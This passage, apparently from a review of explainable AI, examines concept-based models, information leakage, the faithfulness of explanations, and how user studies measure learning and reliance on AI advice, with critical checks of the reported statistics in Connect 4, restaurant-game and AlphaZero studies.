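Correcting every concept nearly always produced a win, so the part of the policy that turns concepts into actions still worked. The soft version did not improve (it went from 10 per cent to zero), but this is poor evidence against residuals, because the soft version had no direction or distance concepts to correct. In the table, correcting four kinds of concept gave fewer wins than correcting two of them. Zabounidis and colleagues think that the corrections to range and target made the policy's predictions of strategy worse. But they ran each policy for only 20 games on the robots, so the gap between 60 and 80 per cent could be chance. No person could correct a robot at every step of a game,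 so the experiment tests the policy rather than a way for people to work with it.

In *Concept-PPO*, which Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, the concepts are objects on the screen of an Atari video game, such as "player" or "enemy". The system divides the screen into small patches, masks those that do not matter for the decision, and assigns the rest to concepts. A helper network, trained on screens that people had annotated, supervises the assignment. Each concept c then receives a weight γ_c, its average share of attention across the screen, and the probability of action i is

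Pr(i | x) = softmaxᵢ( Σ_c γ_c(x) β_c )

where β_c holds the actions that concept c favours by itself and softmax converts the totals into probabilities. Ji and colleagues prove that lowering one weight never brings the agent's behaviour closer to what that concept alone would favour. Concept-PPO also scored higher than the same training method without concepts in five of six games, and about the same in Pong.

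The proof covers only the step from weights to actions. In that formula, only the weights vary with the screen. Playing Pong depends on knowing where the ball is, so the weights must contain information about positions. But a user who sees a patch coloured "ball" cannot tell how the ball's position affected the action. Ji and colleagues asked 30 people which of four kinds of explanation they preferred, and more than 70 per cent chose Concept-PPO's in every game. But one of the two criteria they gave participants was how well the explanation related regions to predefined concepts, which none of the other methods did.

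A more direct test is to force a concept to a new value and watch what the agent does. When Zabounidis and colleagues set "within range" to true, the defenders became much more likely to tag. In *Prism* (2026), researchers overrode the concept behind a Go-playing agent's move 2,500 times, and the move changed in 69.4 per cent of cases. They also found that frequent concepts need not be important. The agent's most common concept was active in a third of all positions, and replacing its moves there with random ones lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for a concept active in 15.4 per cent of positions lowered it by 48.2 points. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) reports that fixing single concepts at 0 or 1 cut a team's win rate in a combat game from 100 per cent to between 0 and 70 per cent, in ten games per setting. These tests establish that the agent uses a concept's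 value, but not that the value means what the concept's name suggests.

A policy can also fail because its list of concepts is too short. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, count a concept as relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that need different actions. For example, a Connect 4 policy without the concept "blocks an opponent's win" could not distinguish positions where it must block from positions where it can safely play elsewhere. Their algorithm uses this criterion to pick a subset of candidate concepts. It recovered the sets that people had chosen by hand and made interventions more effective.

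### Leakage

The values in a bottleneck can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose that after joint training, the email program gives "time pressure" a value of 0.90 in urgent but genuine messages and 0.97 in urgent fraudulent ones. A display that only marks concepts as present or absent shows "present" for both, but f can use the difference to detect fraud. If the worker correctly confirms the concept in a genuine message by setting its value to 1, the program rates the message as more likely to be fraudulent.

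*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns against reading a concept's value as the probability that the concept is present, because the value can also carry other information, a problem called leakage. Limiting values to 0 and 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute the problem to the training goal, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. They add such a penalty. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and Chakraborti (2025) developed scores that measure leakage and found that these strongly predict how a model responds to interventions.

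Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful. He defines leakage about the answer as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the model's value Ĉ carries more information (I) about the answer Y than the true concept C does. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales must either get the missing information another way or make more mistakes. He accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but argues that they cannot do so for any model with an incomplete list.

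I think the reply overlooks a difference that matters to the person taking the advice. If a model has no leakage, its answer depends only on the concepts on the screen. A leaky model may be right more often, but partly for reasons the screen does not show.

Espinosa Zarlenga also proposed conditions under which leakage would leave interventions intact, and a way to encourage them: train the model to answer well when all its concepts have their true values. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that the conditions are not enough. They measure the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

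η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average error after the correction and R_∅ is the average error with no correction. A positive value means that true corrections made the answers worse. Their proof constructs cases in which one of the conditions holds exactly, the other holds as closely as one likes, and the harm is still as large as one likes.

Users rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make the prediction worse. Suppose the email in the example is fraudulent. The link is harmless, but the order does not exist, so the program has misjudged both concepts, and the two mistakes partly cancel. The worker corrects only the link, the probability of fraud falls from 74 to 21 per cent, and she pays. If she had also set "mentions an existing order" to 0, the probability would have risen back to 68 per cent. Verghese and colleagues define harm as an average over many cases,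 so one such message does not count, but they found that partial corrections can also be harmful on average, especially when the list of concepts is incomplete. Training for the case where every concept is corrected did not reliably prevent this. Adding a penalty whenever one more correction increases the error made such harm much rarer and smaller, with no loss of accuracy.

### When an explanation has to be faithful

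Although a bottleneck model leaks information, changing one of its concepts may change its answer, whereas the agent would still play column 6 if S2E's sentence were changed. S2E's encoders receive the boards before and after the move but nothing from inside the agent, so the word "because" in its explanation gives only the purpose that the move serves. If a player who chose columns by rolling a die happened to block a win, S2E would produce the same "because it blocks the opponent from a win".

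Reward shaping complicates this a little. An agent that earned 5 points for every block during training probably favours blocks partly for that reason. But this concerns how the policy came about, and doesn't show what decided the agent's move on a particular board.

An explanation used for teaching may not need to be faithful to the agent's reasoning. A chess coach can explain a grandmaster's move without knowing what the grandmaster was thinking, and the pupil learns something if the explanation is true of that position and useful in others. S2E's sentences can meet both conditions when retrieval is correct. A faithful explanation could even teach less well, because the agent's preference may rest on a pattern that no beginner could apply.

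A person judging advice, by contrast, needs to know whether the AI's answer depended on the listed concepts. Suppose a bird classifier chooses one of two sparrow species and lists "striped chest" among its concepts, but the user can see that the chest is plain. She has good reason to doubt the answer if it depended on the stripes. If the list came from a separate model, the mistake might lie only in the list, and she could reject a correct answer. It is worse if the classifier recognises a species by the branches the birds usually sit on, because a separate model that describes the bird accurately would hide this from her.

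Faithfulness matters less when the user can check the advice herself. In Connect 4, she can see whether playing in column 6 blocks a win. If it does, she has a good reason to play there, regardless of how the agent chose the move. Faithfulness matters most when she cannot check the advice, or when she wants to predict what the system will do next time.

### Explanations written by language models

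S2E can produce only nine sentences about Connect 4, whereas a language model can write a new one for every move, combine concepts that no template covers, and answer follow-up questions. Das and colleagues suggest using a language model to write explanations or add variety to the templates.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models explain an agent's actions in Lunar Lander and in Cartpole, a simpler game about balancing a pole. The models received a state, the agent's action, and numbers that estimate how much each feature of the state, such as tilt or speed, influenced the action. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for *soundness* and from 0 to 2 for *fidelity*. Soundness is whether the explanation is right about the game and the agent's goal, and fidelity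 is whether it names the features with the most influence. The table gives average soundness in Lunar Lander, over 15 states and three runs.

| Language model | Single prompt | Repeated criticism and rewriting | Extra training on 500 examples per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |

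The weaker models often made obvious errors about the physics, such as saying an engine had the opposite of its real effect. DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview, which reason at length before they answer, made almost none, and much stronger models have appeared since. So for simple games like these, getting the physics right is no longer the main difficulty. A small model with extra training did nearly as well, which matters for an app that has to explain every move at low cost.

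Fidelity is harder to achieve. The language models had the influence numbers in their prompts, so a high score means they correctly reported those numbers, which are themselves estimates. Without such help, language models have trouble working out an agent's policy from its behaviour, according to a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that Belouadah and colleagues cite.

The soundness scale has a flaw that would show up with a faulty agent. An explanation scores 0 if it contradicts the agent's goal, for example by saying that the agent pushes left to move away from the landing pad. But a faulty agent might do exactly that. A language model that invented a sensible purpose for the mistake could score higher than one that described it accurately, and the user would not be warned. Template sentences can also make a bad move look reasonable, but a designer can read all nine of them in advance. Nobody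 can do that with free text, and its fluency may lead users to trust it more than its content justifies.

Sometimes the same language model makes the decision and explains it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to make such explanations more faithful. The researchers insert random words or a hint of the user's opinion into the prompt, and reward the model for disclosing the insertion when it affects the answer. The training worked for the kind of insertion it used but carried over less well to the other, so a model trained to disclose the influence of random words may still not disclose the influence of the user's opinion.

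## Measuring whether users perform better

An explanation can describe an AI system's reasoning faithfully without helping the user perform the task better. Only an experiment can show whether it helps, and the result depends on what the researchers measure, which groups they compare and how many people take part.

### Task performance and its stand-ins

The most direct measure is performance on the task itself, such as the score in a game, the share of birds that people identify correctly, or the time they need to finish. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a score is easy to record, but people can do well without using the explanation at all. They consider time a noisy measure. A slow participant may be confused or checking the advice carefully.

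In studies of agents, participants often see an explanation and then predict the agent's next action or identify its goal, as a proxy for task performance. This assumes that people who understand an agent can predict what it will do.

In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could predict an agent's next action in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to climb out. Their method, CAPS, groups similar moments from the agent's runs and draws each group as a node in a diagram. Each node has a plain description, such as "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly", and the arrows leaving it show what the agent does there. The researchers showed 163 online workers a still frame from the simulation and asked which node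 it matched and what the car would do next. Workers had a CAPS diagram, a diagram from one of two older methods, or no diagram.

| Diagram | Participants | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Nodes without descriptions | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Nodes with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Nodes with plain descriptions (CAPS) | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

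Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that 80 per cent of participants got both answers right with the diagram, against 10 per cent without it, but their results table gives 70 and 16 per cent. The gap is large either way, but participants with the diagram could find the node and read the action off the arrow. Liu and colleagues also told participants the correct node before asking about the action. So the study mostly tests whether people can read the diagram. The score without a diagram is also much worse than guessing, since the car has only three possible actions. Liu and colleagues chose this task because the agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive, and a diagram would probably help less where people's guesses are better.

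In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision. They trained four agents to play the maze game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. A hundred people answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

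| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants did better than guessing for every goal only with the video. The result for the forecast of rewards came mainly from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people could recognise because its rewards were negative. Participants thought they understood the sentence about as well as the video, but they were right about half as often with the sentence. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right 20.8 per cent of the time.

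Towers and colleagues list several faults in their study design. Some participants found the instructions confusing, four questions per explanation gave little data, the survey had no attention checks after the start, and the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly. Participants might well score higher on a better survey.

Neither study asked anyone to drive the car or play the game, and a person can be good at predicting an agent without being good at its task. Someone who has noticed that an agent always opens in the middle column of Connect 4 can predict its first move without knowing why the centre matters. A player may also have learned to block every threat but be unable to predict which of two equally good moves the agent will choose. Someone who predicts an agent well also predicts its mistakes, which is useful for a supervisor, but a learner should not copy those mistakes.

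Stand-in tasks also restrict which explanations researchers can test. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation cannot mention the agent's next action if participants have to predict it. Every S2E sentence starts with the action, so it would give away the answer in such a test.

### The score in the Connect 4 study

Das and colleagues measured how people played. Their adjusted task score (ATS) is the total reward a player earns in a game, divided by the number of actions the player takes:

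ATS = Σₙ R(sₙ, aₙ) / N

R(sₙ, aₙ) is the reward for action aₙ in state sₙ, and N is the player's number of actions. The Connect 4 rewards are the same ones used in training the agent: 10 for a win, 5 for a block, 1 for a three-in-a-row, 1 for centre dominance and 0 for any other move. Das and colleagues compared each participant's average over three games before the explanations with their average over three games after.

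Suppose a participant blocks three times, makes no other scoring move and loses after 10 moves. The score is 3 × 5 / 10 = 1.5. In another game, the same participant makes one three-in-a-row and wins on the twelfth move, which gives (1 + 10) / 12 = 0.92. The lost game scores higher partly because two blocks are worth as much as a win. Players can also block only when the opponent threatens to win, so those who stop threats from developing have fewer chances to earn points.

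A graded score can still be justified. The participants were novices playing against a well-trained agent. If they almost never won, counting wins would show no difference between the groups, even if some people had improved a great deal.

The more serious problem is that participants earn points for using the concepts named in the explanations. Four of the five concepts in the Connect 4 sentences earn points. A participant who repeatedly reads "because it provides center dominance" and then plays in the middle earns a point, whether or not the move helps to win the game. Someone in another group might learn to prepare two threats at once, a strong plan in Connect 4, and earn nothing for the preparation. A higher ATS is therefore good evidence that people took up the concepts, but weaker evidence that they became better players.

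Researchers could settle this with an independent measure, such as the number of wins against a weaker opponent or a strong program's rating of every move. Das and colleagues do not report how many games participants won. The problem is milder in their Lunar Lander study. The score there also includes the explained concepts, but it comes from a reward function that others had written for the game.

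### What to compare with

In the Connect 4 study, the group without explanations controls for practice and for watching good play. S2E's sentences also state the move in words, which might by itself make people pay closer attention, so another group read only the action. A further group read the action and its numerical value, which tests whether any extra information about the move would have helped as much.

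The last group read concept sentences chosen by the exact rules, so their results show how much S2E could help if it made no retrieval errors. If people improve with the correct sentences but not with S2E's, the concepts are useful but the retrieval is too unreliable. If neither group improves, more accurate retrieval won't help, and the designers need different concepts or a different way of presenting them.

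Another useful comparison group would have read the five concepts once, as a list of tips, and then watched the agent without explanations. The concepts came from published strategy, so a beginner could learn them from a book. Without this group, nobody can tell how much it helps to attach the concepts to particular moves.

In studies of advice, the label-only group has the same role as the action-only group.

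A comparison between two kinds of explanation is easiest to interpret if they differ in only one respect. The diagrams that Liu and colleagues compared differed in both their descriptions and how they grouped the agent's states, so the descriptions may not account for all of the benefit. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, avoided this problem by presenting a single policy in four formats.

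### Measuring reliance

Overall accuracy can mislead when people take advice from an AI system. If the system is right nine times out of ten, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if they don't understand the advice. Researchers can detect this by reporting accuracy separately for cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not help people reject wrong advice. In one of the comparisons, participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also found no evidence that explanations affected people differently when the advice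 was wrong. The overall gain is consistent with explanations making people a little more willing to follow advice that was usually right.

Splitting the cases this way still leaves a difficulty. If a user and the system would have given the same answer anyway, her final answer does not show whether she relied on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that uses the user's answers before and after the advice. It consists of two ratios:

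- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the user corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = right first answers that the user kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A user who always picks the right side in a disagreement scores 1 on both measures. For example, the office worker might judge ten emails, see the program's label for each, and then give a final answer.

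| Email | First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Agreement |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Agreement |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right | Agreement |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | She accepts a correction |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Right | She accepts a correction |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
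| 8 | Right | Wrong | Right | She resists a mistake |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both are wrong |

On four emails, her first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. She accepted the advice on two of them, so RAIR is 2/4 = 0.5. On two other emails, her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. She kept her answer on one of them, so RSR is 1/2 = 0.5. Her final answers were right for 5 of the 7 emails with right advice and for 1 of the 3 with wrong advice.

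Over-reliance and under-reliance also need formulas, and here researchers differ. A simple version of the first is

over-reliance = wrong advice that the user followed / all wrong advice

which gives 2/3, or 67 per cent, because her final answers to emails 9 and 10 both match wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis instead count only right answers that the user changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and divide by the number of initial disagreements. That gives 1/6, or 17 per cent, for the same behaviour. For under-reliance, dividing the right advice that she rejected by all right advice gives 2/7 (29 per cent), while their formula gives 2/6 (33 per cent). A reader who compares such figures across papers has to check the denominators first.

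Both RAIR and RSR are needed because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more corrections with explanations that included examples than with feature-based ones (higher RAIR), but they also gave up more right answers than with no explanation (lower RSR). *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports a 200-participant experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

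The ratios have practical drawbacks. If the system is wrong on two items out of ten, as in the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, each person can supply at most two cases for RSR, so their ratio can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. It is undefined for anyone whose first answers to both items were wrong. Asking for a first answer may also make people think harder than they would at work, where the advice is often on the screen from the start.

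Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, at least one experiment asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Sixteen studies reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance, while 10 used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 9 used relative self-reliance (RSR). Under-reliance is important to measure because a system that leads people to reject good advice will look safe if researchers count only the bad advice people follow.

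### The AI system on its own

In the email example, the worker's first answers were right five times out of ten and her final answers six times, so the program helped her. But the program alone was right seven times, so the office would have done better to follow its labels without asking her. Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. That was possible here, because she would have been right nine times out of ten if she had picked the right side in every disagreement.

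A study that only compares people with and without AI support can show an improvement even when the AI would do better alone. *In Search of Verifiability* finds that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance, where a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, and raises the question of whether a system that performs at a superhuman level should simply work alone. There may be good reasons to keep a person involved, such as legal responsibility, but improving accuracy would not be one of them. Comparison with the AI alone matters less in teaching, where a Connect 4 agent can teach its pupils well even if it still plays better than they do.

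### How much a small study can show

The Connect 4 study had 15 people in each group. Those who read S2E's sentences improved by about 0.25 points per move more than those without explanations. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.41, which is a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Over a ten-move game, the benefit could be worth a single three-in-a-row or most of a block.

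The comparison with the correct concepts is even less certain. The S2E group improved by 0.04 points per move less than the group whose sentences had no retrieval errors, with an interval from 0.24 less to 0.16 more. Das and colleagues correctly conclude that the errors did not significantly harm performance, but the interval also includes a loss almost as large as the estimated benefit.

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers conventionally call a difference of half a standard deviation medium. With 15 people in each of two groups, the power to detect a medium difference is only about 26 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent takes about 64 people per group. Significant results from small studies can also exaggerate the true difference. With 15 people per group, the observed difference has to be at least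 about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant, even without a correction for multiple tests. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it by about half or more.

Raees and Papangelis found an average of 309 participants per study, often divided among several conditions. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices or online workers, and many of the tasks had little to do with their expertise. More participants would make such results more precise, but would not show how doctors or accountants react to advice about their own work.

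Excluding participants can undo the benefit of random assignment. Das and colleagues removed 9 of the 84 people they recruited for Connect 4 for not finishing, and 13 of the 118 they recruited for Lunar Lander for not finishing or showing no effort. If impatient people were more likely to quit when shown numerical values than when shown concept sentences, the remaining groups would differ in patience as well as in what they had read. The paper gives only the totals, so readers cannot check this. One kind of explanation may be easier to overlook than another, so Sreedharan and colleagues took a similar risk in their Sokoban study when they dropped people who had not reported looking at the explanation. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the exclusion rules in advance, reporting exclusions for each group and repeating the analysis with everyone included.

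The Lunar Lander study had seven groups, and so 21 pairs to compare. Das and colleagues used Tukey's test, which compares every pair while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent. The test does not correct for measuring many outcomes. Tambwekar and Gombolay analysed nine, including ease of use, trust and several versions of a prediction score. They found that people who saw the car crash in an introductory video had a worse attitude towards it (p < 0.05), but with so many outcomes, that could easily be chance. Their main result on prediction is much firmer (p < 0.001).

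### Preferred explanations and useful ones

Gyevnar and Towers argue that people's ratings cannot show whether an explanation works, and that ratings are sensitive to how questions are worded and who answers them. They accept that ratings show what people like. Asking people which explanation helped them would also cost much less than measuring their performance. In the Connect 4 study, however, most people in every group thought they had improved, including those who had seen no explanations.

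Tambwekar and Gombolay tested the relation between preference and usefulness directly. They took the policy of a simulated self-driving car, a small decision tree, and presented it as a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with indented lines, or a short program. Each of 231 participants saw one format. They watched four clips of the car on a three-lane motorway and chose what it would do next from five options, first without the explanation and then with it. They also stated how confident they were, and the main score was

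score = Σᵢ cₐ,ᵢ δₐ,ᵢ − Σᵢ c_b,ᵢ δ_b,ᵢ

where i runs over the four clips, a and b mean after and before the explanation, δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. A person who is "very confident" (0.8) in a wrong prediction and then equally confident in the right one gains 1.6 points. The score therefore penalises explanations that make people surer of their mistakes.

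With the tree diagram, participants correctly predicted an estimated 1.1 more of the four clips than with the paragraph, and 1.3 more than with the simplified text. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. The formats made no significant difference to trust. Since all four formats contained the same rules, the differences in ratings must come from how the rules were presented. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen a format that left people worse at predicting what the car would do. Because the task was prediction, the results do not show which format would help someone supervise a real car.

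Self-reported reliance is somewhat more informative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reports account for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

The average result can also hide differences between users. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, the simplified text compared more favorably with the tree and the program among participants with little computer-science experience than among those with more. Beginners may therefore have a better reason to prefer simplified text than the overall figures suggest.

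## Teaching people a task with an agent's explanations

If explanations can teach people a task, they should perform it better after the explanations stop. Das and colleagues tested this with State2Explanation (S2E) in their Connect 4 study, which took each participant about 20 minutes:

1. The participant read the rules and played two practice games.
2. They played three games that they knew would count.
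3. They watched an expert play three games, one move at a time. What they read beside the expert's moves depended on their group.
4. They played three more scored games without help.
5. They filled in a questionnaire.

The participant always moved first, against a well-trained agent. The researchers did not tell participants that the expert was also a trained agent, because attitudes towards AI could have affected the results. The study therefore tests the lesson's content rather than people's willingness to learn from a machine.

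### Results in Connect 4

The 75 participants, 15 in each group, were novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The table shows the average change in their adjusted task score (reward per move) from before to after the lesson.

| What participants read beside the expert's moves | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.039 | 0.222 |
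| The action | −0.041 | 0.114 |
| The action and the values of all possible moves | −0.104 | 0.346 |
| S2E's concept sentences | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| Correct concept sentences | 0.256 | 0.318 |

Only the groups that read about concepts improved. The three declines are small enough to be chance, so the other groups probably stayed at the same level. They watched three more games and played three more without any measurable improvement in their scores.

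The kind of explanation had a significant effect (ANOVA, F(4, 70) = 8.56, p < 0.001). In pairwise tests, S2E's sentences led to better results than no explanation (t = 3.08, p < 0.05), the action alone (t = 3.25, p < 0.05) and the values (t = 4.03, p < 0.01).

These test results do not quite match the averages and standard deviations in the same paper, which give an F of about 6.4 and, for the comparison with no explanation, a t of 2.75. That t is just under the value of about 2.8 that Tukey's test requires. But Tukey's test pools the variation of all five groups, and the group that read values varied widely. A test of only the two groups being compared gives p ≈ 0.002, or about 0.02 after a Bonferroni correction for all ten pairs. The benefit is probably real, though the evidence for it is weaker than the published tests suggest.

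To compare the benefit with results on other scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by their typical standard deviation. This gives an *effect size* known as Cohen's d:

d = (0.215 − (−0.039)) / 0.21 ≈ 1.2

This effect is large. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average person who read S2E's sentences improved more than about 89 per cent of the people who read none. But with 15 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect size runs from about 0.4 to 2.0, so the true percentage could be from 66 to 98. The size of the benefit also depends on the score used, which rewards most of the concepts mentioned in the sentences. In the companion study with Lunar Lander, S2E's full sentences brought no gain, and participants improved significantly only with a shortened form.

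Participants could not tell whether the lesson had worked. On a five-point scale, agreement was high in all five groups that their play had improved after they watched the expert and saw its reasoning. The four groups with explanations also agreed that these had improved their understanding of the game, even though one of these groups had read only sentences like "Play column 6".

Das and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. The wording may have contributed, since it invited agreement and mentioned reasoning that one group had never seen.

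### Advice that names a subgoal

The same three researchers had already studied learners who get advice during a task and then lose it. For *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) built a restaurant game in which the player controls a chef and must deliver several meals by set times. A planning program works out the best sequence of actions and recommends the next one. If the player does something else, the program makes a new plan from there.

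A *subgoal* is a part of the overall goal, in this case a single meal. The designers list the subgoals in advance. Once the program has a plan, it searches for the meal that each action serves and fills in a template with the action, the ingredient or kitchen station, and the meal. Players saw one of three kinds of recommendation:

- The action alone: "Chop the tomato."
- The action with its *causal links*, the later steps that it makes possible: "Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal."
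- The action with its subgoal: "Chop the tomato for the salad meal."

Causal links can be too broad, as here, or too narrow. For the recommendation "Move the salmon to the cooking station", the causal link is cooking the salmon, which is obvious, while the subgoal is making the teriyaki salmon meal. A subgoal also comes from the plan behind the recommendation, whereas S2E's sentences come from a separate model that takes only the board as input.

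The study had 105 novices in seven groups of 15. One group got no advice. Three groups got good advice, each with a different kind of recommendation, and the other three got the same kinds of recommendation but with about 15 per cent of the advice wrong. Everyone played a tutorial and a practice game, then two games in which the advised groups had to spot bad suggestions as well as deliver meals on time. Nobody had advice in the last game. The main measure was how late the meals were in total.

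When some of the advice was faulty, all three groups followed the good suggestions at similarly high rates. In the game with an Asian menu, players who saw subgoals avoided significantly more bad suggestions than players who saw only actions (t(42) = 2.80, p < 0.05) or causal links (t(42) = 2.95, p < 0.05). In the game with an Italian menu, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant.

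The researchers produced the errors by replacing the right action with one for a randomly chosen later meal, which probably helped the subgoal group. A player rushing to finish the sushi who reads "for the soup" can see at once that something is wrong. If the program had recommended a clumsy way to make the right meal, the explanation would still have named the right meal, so it wouldn't have revealed the error.

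When the advice was good, players who saw subgoals delivered meals with less delay than players who saw causal links or received no advice. These differences were significant in both games, but they show only how explained advice helps people while they still have it.

In the last game, which tested learning, the two groups that had seen subgoals had the shortest delays, whether their advice had been good or faulty. Each did significantly better than the players who had received faulty advice without explanations (t(67) = 2.83 and 2.87, both p < 0.05), but not significantly better than any other group, including the players who had never had any advice.

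Das and colleagues conclude that subgoals train people to do the task. They may be right, but the result could also mean that faulty advice without a reason teaches bad habits and that subgoals protect people from them. The number in brackets, 67, is another reason for doubt. It is the *degrees of freedom*, which in this kind of analysis equals the number of participants minus the number of groups, so 105 people in seven groups should give 98. A value of 67 corresponds to 74 people, and Das and colleagues do not say what happened to the other 31.

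### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Novices can learn from ideas already in books, but top chess players know those ideas, so an AI system has to offer them something new. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their study, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for such ideas without specifying in advance what they might be.

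AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and others it rejected, and recorded the activity inside its network after each move. They then looked for a list of numbers v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a rejected one. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Many lists can satisfy this condition, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. The list represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. It has no name, and it may be useless or already familiar.

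Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate each concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

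Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts and solved four puzzles for each one. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
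|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on the same square one move later, after using it to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king. That weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, but giving up a queen for a long-term advantage goes against what players learn.

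Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to be consistent with these counts. If each concept counts as one case, whole-number changes with that average and that pattern of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32. The p-value would then be at least about 0.02, so the gain is less certain than the reported error implies.

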